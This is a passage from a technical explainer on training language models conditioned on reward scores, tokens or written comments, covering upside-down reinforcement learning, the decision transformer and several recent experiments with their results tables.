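The commands did control behaviour. In a simulated moon-landing task, one trained agent's scores had a correlation of about 0.98 with the scores requested. The method did better than standard algorithms on some tasks and worse on others. It still performed well when Srivastava and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each episode, which made the standard algorithms unstable, very slow or useless. But feeding the command in alongside the state gave erratic results, so they used networks in which the command multiplies internal signals, which strengthens its effect on the output.

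At about the same time, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They tried two kinds of label: the total reward that followed an action, and the action's advantage over a learned prediction. When they trained only on a log from a mediocre policy, the total-reward version did about as well as plain imitation, while the advantage version did better than the policy that produced the log. The equivalent for a language model would be to label each response by how far its reward was above or below the average for its prompt, so a decent answer to a very hard question could get a high label. Both versions still performed worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

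### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave this task to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They wrote each logged episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

$$\big(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots\big), \qquad \hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

The return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Rewards of 1, 0 and 4 give returns-to-go of 5, 4 and 4. The sequence contains these sums instead of the individual rewards because the model has to choose actions based on future rewards.

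During training, the model receives a stretch of the sequence, 30 steps long for most of the Atari games. At each state it predicts the action that the log contains, using only the entries up to that point. For a discrete set of actions the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t}\big),$$

which is the usual language-modelling loss applied to actions. Nothing in it favours high rewards. Those enter when the user chooses a target return, say 5. The model picks an action, the environment returns a reward of 1 and a new state, and the program lowers the target to 4 before asking for the next action. This continues until the episode ends.

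Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns a value function from the log and deliberately makes pessimistic estimates for actions that the log does not support. They also compared it with models that imitate either the whole log or its best 10%. For Atari, they used 500,000 steps from another agent's training and scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

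| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Imitating everything | Imitating the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Breakout score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 97.5 over three runs. On Qbert, the decision transformer scored far below CQL and no better than plain imitation. On nine datasets of simulated walking robots from the D4RL benchmark, it averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9, where an expert scores 100, but CQL scored higher on four of the nine.

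The decision transformer did only about as well as filtering on simulated robots. Across eight datasets, six of them from D4RL, imitating the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7 and the decision transformer averaged 56.1. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best fraction to imitate requires testing policies in the environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid. Filtering did badly on Atari, probably because a tenth of a small dataset is too little to learn from. A return-conditioned model also trains on the losing games, and it can still learn from them how the ball bounces.

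The most relevant experiment for language models delayed the whole reward until the last step. On three logs of a one-legged hopping robot, CQL's scores dropped from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0, while the decision transformer lost at most 7 points on any log. The delay did not affect filtering, which uses only each episode's total reward. Filtering scored 102.6, 65.9 and 70.6, against the decision transformer's 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5. Late rewards therefore favor return-conditioning over CQL but give little reason to prefer it to filtering.

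### From game moves to tokens

In the token-level view of a language model, each token is an action, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. The return-to-go is therefore the same at every token. If a 300-token answer earned a reward of 2, the label is 2 at all 300 positions, and repeating it tells the model nothing. The states are redundant too, because each one just repeats the earlier tokens. All that remains of the decision transformer's sequence is a label $g$, the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, with the loss

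$$-\log \pi(y \mid x, g) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, g, y_{<t}).$$

The method is supervised fine-tuning with a short reward label, such as "reward: 2", added to the prompt. It needs only one scored response per prompt, and it doesn't require a value function or the behaviour policy's probabilities. The label has to come before the response because a language model can base each token only on the text before it.

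The reduction has two disadvantages. In a game, the target shrinks as the model collects reward, so the model can track how much remains and adjust after a setback. A language model receives its reward only after finishing the response, too late to change it. The log also provides fewer distinct commands to train on. Upside-down reinforcement learning gets a different command from each stretch of an episode, but all stretches of a response that run to its end have the same return, and all those that stop earlier have a return of zero.

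Multi-turn dialogue restores much of this. Suppose a user rates three successive replies 1, 0 and 2, which gives returns-to-go of 3, 2 and 2. The second reply was rated 0, perhaps because it only asked a clarifying question, but its label is 2 because it includes the later reward. If each reply's label were just its own rating, the model would learn to associate clarifying questions with failure. In use, the program can subtract each rating from the target before the next turn, as in a game. The user's replies also make the outcome partly random, which causes problems for return-conditioned models.

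### What the trained model samples from

Suppose that the reference model produced the logged responses and that a response $y$ receives the label $g$ with probability $P(g \mid x,y)$. If a reward model assigns the labels, this probability is simply 1 for the response's actual score and 0 for any other. The expected loss for one prompt is

$$-\sum_g P(g \mid x) \sum_y P(y \mid x,g)\,\log \pi(y \mid x,g).$$

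For each label, the inner sum is the cross-entropy between the logged responses with that label and the model's responses to it, which is lowest when the two distributions match. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$\pi(y \mid x,g) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(g \mid x,y)}{P(g \mid x)}.$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for actions in games and robotics, with the behaviour policy in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the text comes from a source other than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, that source's distribution likewise replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula, as it did for weighting.

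Asking for the highest reward works poorly on the toy prompt with four possible responses. Only D has a reward of 3, so a model asked for exactly 3 always answers D, and the KL penalty cancels the whole reward. If D is missing from the log, as it was in the earlier example, no examples have the label 3. Counting would then estimate both $P(3 \mid x,D)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D \mid x)$ and $P(3 \mid x)$ as zero, and the formula would be zero divided by zero. The response would depend entirely on how the network extrapolates from the labels 0, 1 and 2.

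### Asking for success

A different kind of label reproduces $\pi^*$, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Mark each logged response as a success or a failure at random, with

$$P(\text{success} \mid x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, so that the probability never exceeds 1. Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives

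$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{success}) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\exp\big(-r_{\max}/\beta\big)}{P(\text{success} \mid x)}.$$

The factor $\exp(-r_{\max}/\beta)$ is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. What remains is exactly $\pi^*$. For the toy prompt with $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Chance of success | Product | Probability given success |
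|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.15 | 0.368 | 0.055 | 0.323 |
| D (reward 3) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.293 |

The products sum to 0.171, and the last column matches the optimum calculated earlier. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average success rate falls to 0.077 and D's share rises to 0.65, as before. Stronger optimisation thus means a stricter definition of success, which fewer logged examples meet.

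The model also learns which tokens to prefer from a single label on a complete response. The trained model's probability for each token is the reference probability multiplied by the ratio of the chance of success after that token to the chance before it. Suppose that A and D both begin with "Yes", while B and C begin with "No". After "Yes", the chance of success falls from 0.171 to 0.136, because "Yes" leads to A far more often than to D. The probability of "Yes" therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.44. Once the model has written "Yes", continuing towards D raises the chance of success from 0.136 to 1, so the probability of that continuation rises from 0.09 to 0.67. The overall probability of D is 0.44 × 0.67, or about 0.29, as in the table.

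Kumar and colleagues found another way to reach the same optimum, which keeps the numerical labels. They maximise reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. The solution combines the ordinary return-conditioned model with a rule that draws each target $g$ with probability proportional to $P(g \mid x)\exp(g/\beta)$. For the toy prompt, the rule requests a reward of 3 in 29% of cases, 2 in 32%, 1 in 24% and 0 in 15%. It sometimes requests the worst reward because the KL penalty requires some probability on A, and here the responses vary only because the targets do.

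The rule assumes that we know which rewards are achievable for each prompt. In practice, Kumar and colleagues drew targets from one bell curve for all states, and evaluated their agents with a fixed target one standard deviation above the curve's mean. A success label is easier to use because the same word works for every prompt.

Schmidhuber's paper also includes a command for "more than" some amount of reward. If the trainer tags each response with every threshold it meets, requesting a threshold produces the same distribution as filtering at that threshold.

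| Request | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Exactly 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| At least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| At least 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| Success | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 1.23 |

In the ideal case, return-conditioning has the same possible targets as filtering and weighting. Any advantage must come from the failures, which train the same network and may help it understand the task. Return-conditioning also has a statistical disadvantage. About 17 of 100 logged responses to the toy prompt would count as successes, while exponential weights on the same 100 are roughly as informative as 38 equally weighted responses. Kumar and colleagues expected their unweighted loss to be less noisy than a weighted one, but both of their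 versions improved substantially when they added exponential weights.

### When the label is a sentence

The label can be a written comment instead of a number. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a feedback-conditional policy on such labels. They collect responses from the reference model, obtain a comment $c$ on each one, and put the comment between special markers in front of the prompt. They then fine-tune the model to produce the response that received the comment. To use the model, the user writes the comment they would like the response to earn, such as "correct and concise". Training the model to produce the comment from the response would teach it to be a critic.

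Bayes' rule applies as before, with $c$ in place of $g$:

$$\pi(y \mid x,c) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(c \mid x,y)}{P(c \mid x)}.$$

Compare this with the formula for $\pi^*$, where the reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The two agree if $\beta = 1$ and

$$r(x,y) = \log P(c \mid x,y).$$

Requesting a comment is therefore equivalent to KL-penalised reinforcement learning in which the reward is the log-probability of getting that comment. Suppose a reviewer would write "correct and concise" about one answer 50% of the time and about another 5% of the time. The rewards are then −0.69 and −3.00, and requesting that comment makes the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's ten times what it was under the reference model.

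This reward measures how well an answer fits the comment, which can differ from how good the answer is. For example, a brilliant ten-page proof has a low implied reward for the comment "correct and concise". The strength of the KL penalty is also fixed at $\beta = 1$. In principle, a developer could weaken the penalty by requesting the same comment from two independent reviewers, which squares the comment's probability and is equivalent to setting $\beta = 0.5$.

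Luo and colleagues also consider tasks with checkable answers, where correct responses always receive the positive comment and incorrect ones never do. The formula then gives the reference model restricted to correct responses, the same result as filtering. They show that this policy maximises the rate of correct answers even without a KL penalty, though many other policies also do.

The main attraction of using sentences as labels is that a model might be able to follow an ideal label that never appears in the log. A language model trained on "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" has already seen all the words in "correct and concise", whereas a network trained only on the labels 0, 1 and 2 has little information about what to produce for 3. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of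 bananas and surfers. The analogy makes the idea plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether language models combine comments in this way. Luo and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations, where the comment on one reply would come before the next reply, to future work.

### Forward and reverse KL

Return-conditioned training and KL-penalised reinforcement learning can have the same optimum, but they approach it differently. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, the reverse KL divergence, an average over the policy's own responses. Korbak and colleagues identify this with variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the policy is optimal. In the toy case, where success stands in for optimality, the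 best objective value is 1.23. Subtracting $r_{\max} = 3$ gives −1.77, which is the logarithm of the overall success rate of 0.171, so the bound holds with equality at the optimum.

Luo and colleagues could not minimise the reverse KL directly, because it requires $\log P(c \mid x,y)$ for each response that the policy generates. A person can write a comment but cannot say how probable that comment was. They therefore minimise the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions:

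$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x,c) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x,c)\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x,c)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x,c)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The expectation is now over responses that received the comment $c$, and the log already contains samples of those. The probability of the comment no longer appears in any term that depends on the policy. Any particular comment may have only a handful of examples, so Luo and colleagues average the loss over all comments, weighted by frequency. This gives ordinary likelihood training on every response and its comment, without sorting the comments into good and bad.

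Minimising the forward or the reverse KL gives the same policy if the model can represent the target exactly, but different policies if it cannot. Suppose the target distribution gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" half the probability each, and a crude model picks each word independently. The forward KL heavily penalises missing any output that the target produces, so the best model matches each word's frequency and produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The reverse KL heavily penalises any output that the target never produces, so the best model always gives the same city. Real language models condition each word on the earlier ones and avoid this particular error, but a limited model still tends to spread its probability too widely when trained with the forward KL and to lose variety when trained with the reverse KL.

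*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the Bayesian posterior only as it converges, and developers often stop training earlier. A return-conditioned model has a different limitation, since it must learn how to respond to a rare label from the few logged examples that carry it. The direction of the KL also determines where the training text comes from. The forward KL needs samples from the target, which a log with enough successes can provide, whereas the reverse KL needs samples from the policy, and these change with every update.

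## What have experiments with reward- and feedback-conditioned language models found?

Experiments with return-conditioned language models have used scores, single tokens and written reviews as labels. Early experiments mostly used return conditioning instead of online training, while newer ones combine the two.

### Numerical scores

Hu and colleagues tested the simplest version, which they call conditional alignment. They wrote each logged response's reward-model score as a decimal number between the user's instruction and the response, then fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 such examples. At test time they set the score to 5.0, although most scores in the log were between −2.5 and 2.5.

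The score clearly affected the model's responses. When asked how to improve one's time management, the model gave a list of tips at a score of 5, replied with a short question at 0, and produced an unrelated line about writing Python code at −5.

Hu and colleagues compared this model with the fine-tuned model they started from and with models trained by filtering, weighting and PPO. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 160 prompts from two benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 10.

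| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the score | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| Weighting | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |

Conditioning and PPO perform about equally here. Each leads on one set of prompts, and an average gap of 0.04 on 160 prompts is too small to separate them. Human raters also ranked these two together at the top and weighting at the bottom, but they placed filtering above plain fine-tuning. Filtering also came out ahead of plain fine-tuning when Hu and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into ranks for each prompt, because a lead of 0.1 points can then count as a whole rank. The order of filtering and plain fine-tuning therefore depends on the measure.

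The human reviewers judged richness of content, clarity and friendliness, but not truthfulness. This omission matters for factual questions, such as how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditioned model's answer was 200 million, with supporting figures attributed to the International Telecommunication Union. The PPO model's answer was 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 scored the conditioned model's answer 9 and the PPO model's 7, and its written assessment included praise for the detail but no doubts about either number.

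GPT-4 also saw all five answers in one prompt, and the published template puts the conditioned model's answer first. If Hu and colleagues always used that order, it may have helped their method a little in GPT-4's evaluation, but it cannot explain the human ranking.

A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how selective it was. Filtering kept every response above the average score, while the conditioned model was asked for responses at the very top of the scale. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the weighted model replied with two words, the filtered model with two sentences, and the conditioned model with a full paragraph. A model trained on only the best tenth of the log might also have given fuller answers. On simulated robots, this stricter filtering did as well as the decision transformer.

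### Good and bad tokens

A label with only two values can also work, and developers can apply it during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of text or code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" token in front of it if the score reached a threshold and a "bad" token if it didn't. To use a model, they started its output with the "good" token.

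They tried this on three problems: toxic language, leaks of personal information, and Python code that breaks the official style guide. For toxicity, the average score of 4,096 generated samples fell thirteenfold, from 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training to 0.0011 with conditioning. Filtering was also effective, and on code style it did better than conditioning. But on personal information and code style, filtering moved the model furthest from GPT-3's output distribution, and Korbak and colleagues used that distance as a rough measure of lost general ability. Two forms of weighting reduced the unwanted text only slightly and still lowered general ability considerably. Weighting also did poorly in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

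The conditioned models kept most of their ability. They slightly beat ordinary pre-training at predicting the last word of a passage, and after further fine-tuning they came closer to it than the other methods did on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The exception was programming, where filtering and both forms of weighting matched or beat conditioning on HumanEval, a test of whether generated code works. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering caught up with ordinary pre-training.

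Korbak and colleagues found that putting a label token before each sentence or line worked much better than putting one before the whole document. If one sentence in a page of forty is abusive, a label for the page marks 39 harmless sentences as bad. A single score for a long chatbot response has the same weakness.

Introducing the labels earlier also helped. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013 when Korbak and colleagues used the labels throughout pre-training, 0.0018 when they introduced them halfway, and 0.0023 when they used them only for the last tenth. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the finished models, but left it out of the comparison because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

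The conditioned models were also less likely to produce bad output when given prompts designed to elicit it. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write such prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful ones as examples for new ones. The conditioned models' scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models, but kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off.

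All these scores come from the same automatic tools that labeled the training data, so the experiments cannot show whether the models also avoid toxic text that the classifier misses. The models were very small by later standards. But Google's PaLM 2 used control tokens at a much larger scale, on a fraction of its pre-training data, and Korbak and colleagues cite its good results on toxicity.

### Quantiles, sources and attributes

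Between 2022 and 2024, several methods changed what the label describes. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) sorts a model's own samples into quantiles by reward, gives each quantile a token, and draws new samples conditioned on the best quantile's token. The best quantile always contains examples, so the model is never conditioned on a score that no example has. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) labels each conversation by its source, GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. This label requires no extra annotation, but it cannot separate the quality of GPT-4's answers from their style.

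Two other methods use several labels at once. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and the user sets a value for each. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the scores of several reward models in the prompt, so users can choose a trade-off, for instance between helpfulness and harmlessness, without retraining the model.

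### Written comments

*Chain of Hindsight* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) conditions the model on words instead of numbers. It trains on sequences that contain several answers to one prompt, each with a phrase that marks it as better or worse. After training, the user supplies the positive phrase. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in work on longer critiques. Early studies used a critique to obtain a better answer and then trained on that answer alone, while ALT, a 2024 method, kept the feedback as an input during training.

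The most detailed results come from the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, write eight answers to each problem in a large mathematics dataset. They dropped the problems where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, wrote a comment on every answer. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with general reasoning questions from many subjects.

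An online stage follows this offline stage. The model answers new prompts, conditioned on a randomly chosen positive comment, and the reviewer comments on each answer. The model then trains on each answer together with its new comment, still using a plain likelihood loss. If an answer conditioned on "correct and clear" turns out to be wrong, it enters the training data as an example of a wrong answer.

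The main baselines were filtering for correct answers and GRPO with numerical scores from the same reviewer.

| Training | Mathematics (5 benchmarks) | General reasoning (3 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtering | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

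In mathematics, the offline stage contributed 1.8 of the 11.7 points gained, or about 15%, and the online stage contributed the other 9.9. In general reasoning, the offline stage contributed 4.8 of 9.1 points, slightly more than half. Some of that offline gain may come from the base model learning to write complete answers in a suitable format, since filtering produced a larger gain. On both sets of tasks, training on a fixed log with comments worked slightly less well than training on a fixed log with the wrong answers removed.

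With both stages, the comment-trained model roughly tied with the best GRPO run on each set of tasks. It scored higher than GRPO on three of the mathematics benchmarks and lower on two. The tie depends on how many updates the model makes before writing new answers. The run shown in the table was semi-online, meaning the model answered 2,048 prompts and made four updates before answering more. With 512 prompts and one update per round, it reached only 35.3%, about three points below GRPO.

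#### What the model did with the comments

Luo and colleagues tested the offline model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with each of four comments. The base model solved 63.8% of these problems without a comment.

| Comment requested | Accuracy | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
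| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The fall to 17.1% shows that the model learned to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Although it had also trained on the bad ones, it still did better than the base model when it received a positive comment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, scored between 76% and 78% under all four comments, so it largely ignored them.

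The two middle rows give some evidence on whether a model can combine qualities it has seen separately. Both comments describe a correct answer, but the model was less accurate with them than the base model. It did add the unnecessary code as requested. Perhaps long answers and answers with code were more often wrong in the training data, and that association affected the model's answers more than the word "correct" did.

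The reviewer could check each final result against the reference answer. If it labeled only correct answers as correct, conditioning on that label would, by Bayes' rule, give a policy that is right on every problem the base model can sometimes solve. Even with the best comment, the trained model fell far short of this ideal, at 68.5%, because asking for a correct answer doesn't help the model find one.

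#### What the experiment leaves untested

Comments could in principle carry much more information than a score, but this experiment hardly tested that. The instructions for the training comments allowed the reviewer to give only general judgements, such as "sound but not complete", and ruled out saying where an answer went wrong. Luo and colleagues also still relied on numbers, using the reviewer's scores to decide which comments counted as positive.

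To test the effect of comment quality, Tayal and colleagues replaced the reviewer's comments with casual remarks in the style of an ordinary user. The mathematics average fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the base model. But the simulated users had also seen the reference answer, and real users are often wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones too.

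In the online stage, requests for concise answers caused a feedback loop. Short answers earned praise for being concise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. After Luo and colleagues removed all comments about length, answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

Training the model to write the comment from the answer, instead of the answer from the comment, cut its mathematics average to 9.1%. This method, called critique fine-tuning, can work well with detailed critiques, but it failed with these short comments.

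Luo and colleagues also suggest that their method is less prone to over-optimisation. Late in training, the reviewer scored the GRPO model's answers higher than their own model's, although the two models were about equally accurate. That fits the idea that GRPO was training its model to score well with the reviewer, but the higher scores came with no visible loss of accuracy.

### Reward tokens inside GRPO

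Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations can make a model so consistent that all the responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reward tokens to keep the responses in each group varied.

Zhong and colleagues' models complete tasks such as finding and moving files by calling software functions over several turns. A run gets a reward of 1 if it makes all the required calls and leaves the files or other data in the right state, and 0 otherwise. In the first stage, they fine-tune a model on equal numbers of expert and failed runs, with a token for high or low reward in the user's first message. The second stage uses GRPO with groups of five runs, each given one of the two tokens at random. At test time the model always gets the high-reward token.

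Suppose that a model succeeds 95% of the time. All five runs then succeed in 77% of groups. If the low-reward token reduces the success rate to 20%, and each run has an even chance of receiving either token, the average success rate is 57.5% and only about 8% of groups have identical rewards. Zhong and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the expected variance of the rewards within a group:

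$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2\big] \ge \frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2,$$

where $G$ is the group size, $p$ the chance of drawing the high-reward token and $\epsilon$ the difference between the mean rewards under the two tokens. With $G = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound is $0.2\,\epsilon^2$. If the model ignores the tokens, $\epsilon$ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

They tested this by adding the tokens to each stage separately.

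| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert runs only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Expert runs only | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Expert and failed runs with tokens | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Expert and failed runs with tokens | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The tokens did not help a model that had not seen them during fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself, which accounted for 25 of the 36.25 points for Qwen and 11.25 of the 13.75 for Llama. Qwen may have gained more because it had produced the failed runs itself, which would fit Arnal and colleagues' argument that a model learns little from another policy's mistakes.

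The evidence for using tokens during reinforcement learning is weaker. The test set has only 80 tasks, so Qwen's gain of 11.25 points amounts to nine tasks, and Llama's gain to two. Zhong and colleagues give no error bars, but if the tasks are independent, Qwen's gain is a little under two standard errors.

The published settings also differed in other ways. Fine-tuning with tokens used five passes through the data, while fine-tuning on expert runs used two passes through half as many examples. The batch size was 256 for GRPO with tokens and 64 for ordinary GRPO. Part of either gain could come from these differences.

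Zhong and colleagues found that the tokens did not merely make the model more random. In the best Qwen run, the randomness of the model's choices fell by about half while its reward rose. They also measured variety within groups directly, reporting an average gap of 3.58 between the highest and lowest advantage in a group with tokens and 3.46 without them. These figures probably describe whole batches, because the largest possible gap in a group of five rewards, each 0 or 1, is 2.5.

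The best Qwen model also beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 61.25%. But Qwen had trained on 720 tasks from the same benchmark and Claude had not, so the result shows that specialised training can raise scores on this benchmark, not that Qwen is generally better at using tools.

### Instructions during training only

A model can also explore using labels and then learn to work without them. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, add general advice, such as to look for symmetry, to mathematics problems. The advice is meant to make the model try approaches it would otherwise rarely use, not to describe how good an answer was, as a reward label does.

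For each problem, the model writes eight answers, five with a different piece of advice each and three without any. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then reinforces the answers that earned a reward under the prompts that produced them. At the same time, a second loss, which amounts to filtering, trains the model to give the correct answers from the problem alone.

Dilkes and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and tested them without advice on five mathematics benchmarks. Over five training runs of the smaller model, average accuracy rose from 24.4% with DAPO alone to 25.6% with advice and a second loss added in training. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. With advice but no second loss, accuracy was 24.8%, not clearly better than with DAPO alone.

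The filter was important. In a single run without it, the model also imitated its own wrong answers and finished 12.9% below DAPO in relative terms.

The gain did not carry over to the larger model, whose accuracy fell from 36.1% to 34.5% over three runs, although the confidence interval for the change includes zero. Dilkes and colleagues also drew 256 answers to each problem from the untrained models and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Advice raised this share from 51.2% to 54.4% for the smaller model but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for the larger one. The larger model may therefore have failed to improve because advice gave it no new successes to learn from. Developers could run this check before training.

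Even the positive result is modest. Four of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and Dilkes and colleagues chose their final method partly using the results of one run that they then included in the average. They compared it only with DAPO, not with other ways of varying the prompt. They also mention concurrent work by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), who had a stronger model write a strategy for each problem and reported better results than GRPO.

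### Choosing the signal

Offline conditioning has worked best for qualities that a model can control as it writes. Korbak and colleagues cut toxicity thirteenfold, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments, a comment about code more than tripled the share of answers that contained code. Accuracy in mathematics rose by less than two points before the online stage. Almost any model can leave out an insult, but a correct answer requires the ability to solve the problem. These experiments differ in model size, data and measures, so the pattern is only suggestive.

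Whether to label failures or delete them seems to depend on how much else a model can learn from them. Korbak and colleagues trained from scratch, and a page with one abusive sentence still contains a lot of ordinary English. Deleting such pages made the model less capable, while labelling their sentences mostly did not. Luo and colleagues started from a model that could already handle language and a good deal of mathematics. It had less to learn from its wrong answers, and filtering them out worked slightly better than labelling them. A developer who aligns a finished model is usually closer to this second situation, so filtering is the baseline that other methods should be compared with.

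Zhong and colleagues' ablation shows that a model learns what a special token means only if training pairs it with both good and bad examples. Plain instructions don't need this training because language models already follow them. Comments use familiar words, but a model may still need training to follow them. A request for an incoherent answer hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the model trained on comments complied.

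None of these experiments compares a number, a token and a sentence as labels for the same responses, so the case for richer labels is still mostly theoretical. Luo and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for this comparison, because their reviewer gave every answer both a comment and a score from 0 to 10. Training one copy of the model on the comments and another on the scores would show whether comments produce a better model than scores do.

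## When does asking for a high reward fail to produce one?

A return-conditioned model imitates the behaviour that preceded a given reward in the log. Asking it for a high reward can fail if the logged behaviour earned that reward by luck, if the log has too few examples of that reward, or if earning it requires combining parts of several episodes.

### Rewards earned by luck

Suppose a chatbot's log contains two answers to the same question, in equal numbers. One is a plain answer that every user rates 4. The other is a joke that a fifth of users rate 5 and the rest rate 1, for a mean of 1.8. Every 5 in the log belongs to the joke, so a model asked for a 5 always tells the joke and averages 1.8, even if it is trained on more data of the same kind.

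Labelling each answer with its average rating solves the problem. The plain answer gets the label 4 and the joke gets 1.8, so a model asked for the highest label, 4, always gives the plain answer.

| Method | Share of plain answers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Request a rating of 5 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Weight by exp(rating) | 0.63 | 3.19 |
| Keep ratings above the log's mean of 2.9 | 0.83 | 3.63 |
| Label with average ratings, request 4 | 1 | 4.00 |

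Luck also biases filtering and weighting, though less so. Exponential weighting favors the joke as much as if it always scored 3.46, because its few 5s get much larger weights. If the same weighting used each answer's average rating, the model would give the plain answer 90% of the time. REINFORCE and DRO's squared loss do not have this bias, since only an answer's mean reward affects their optimum.

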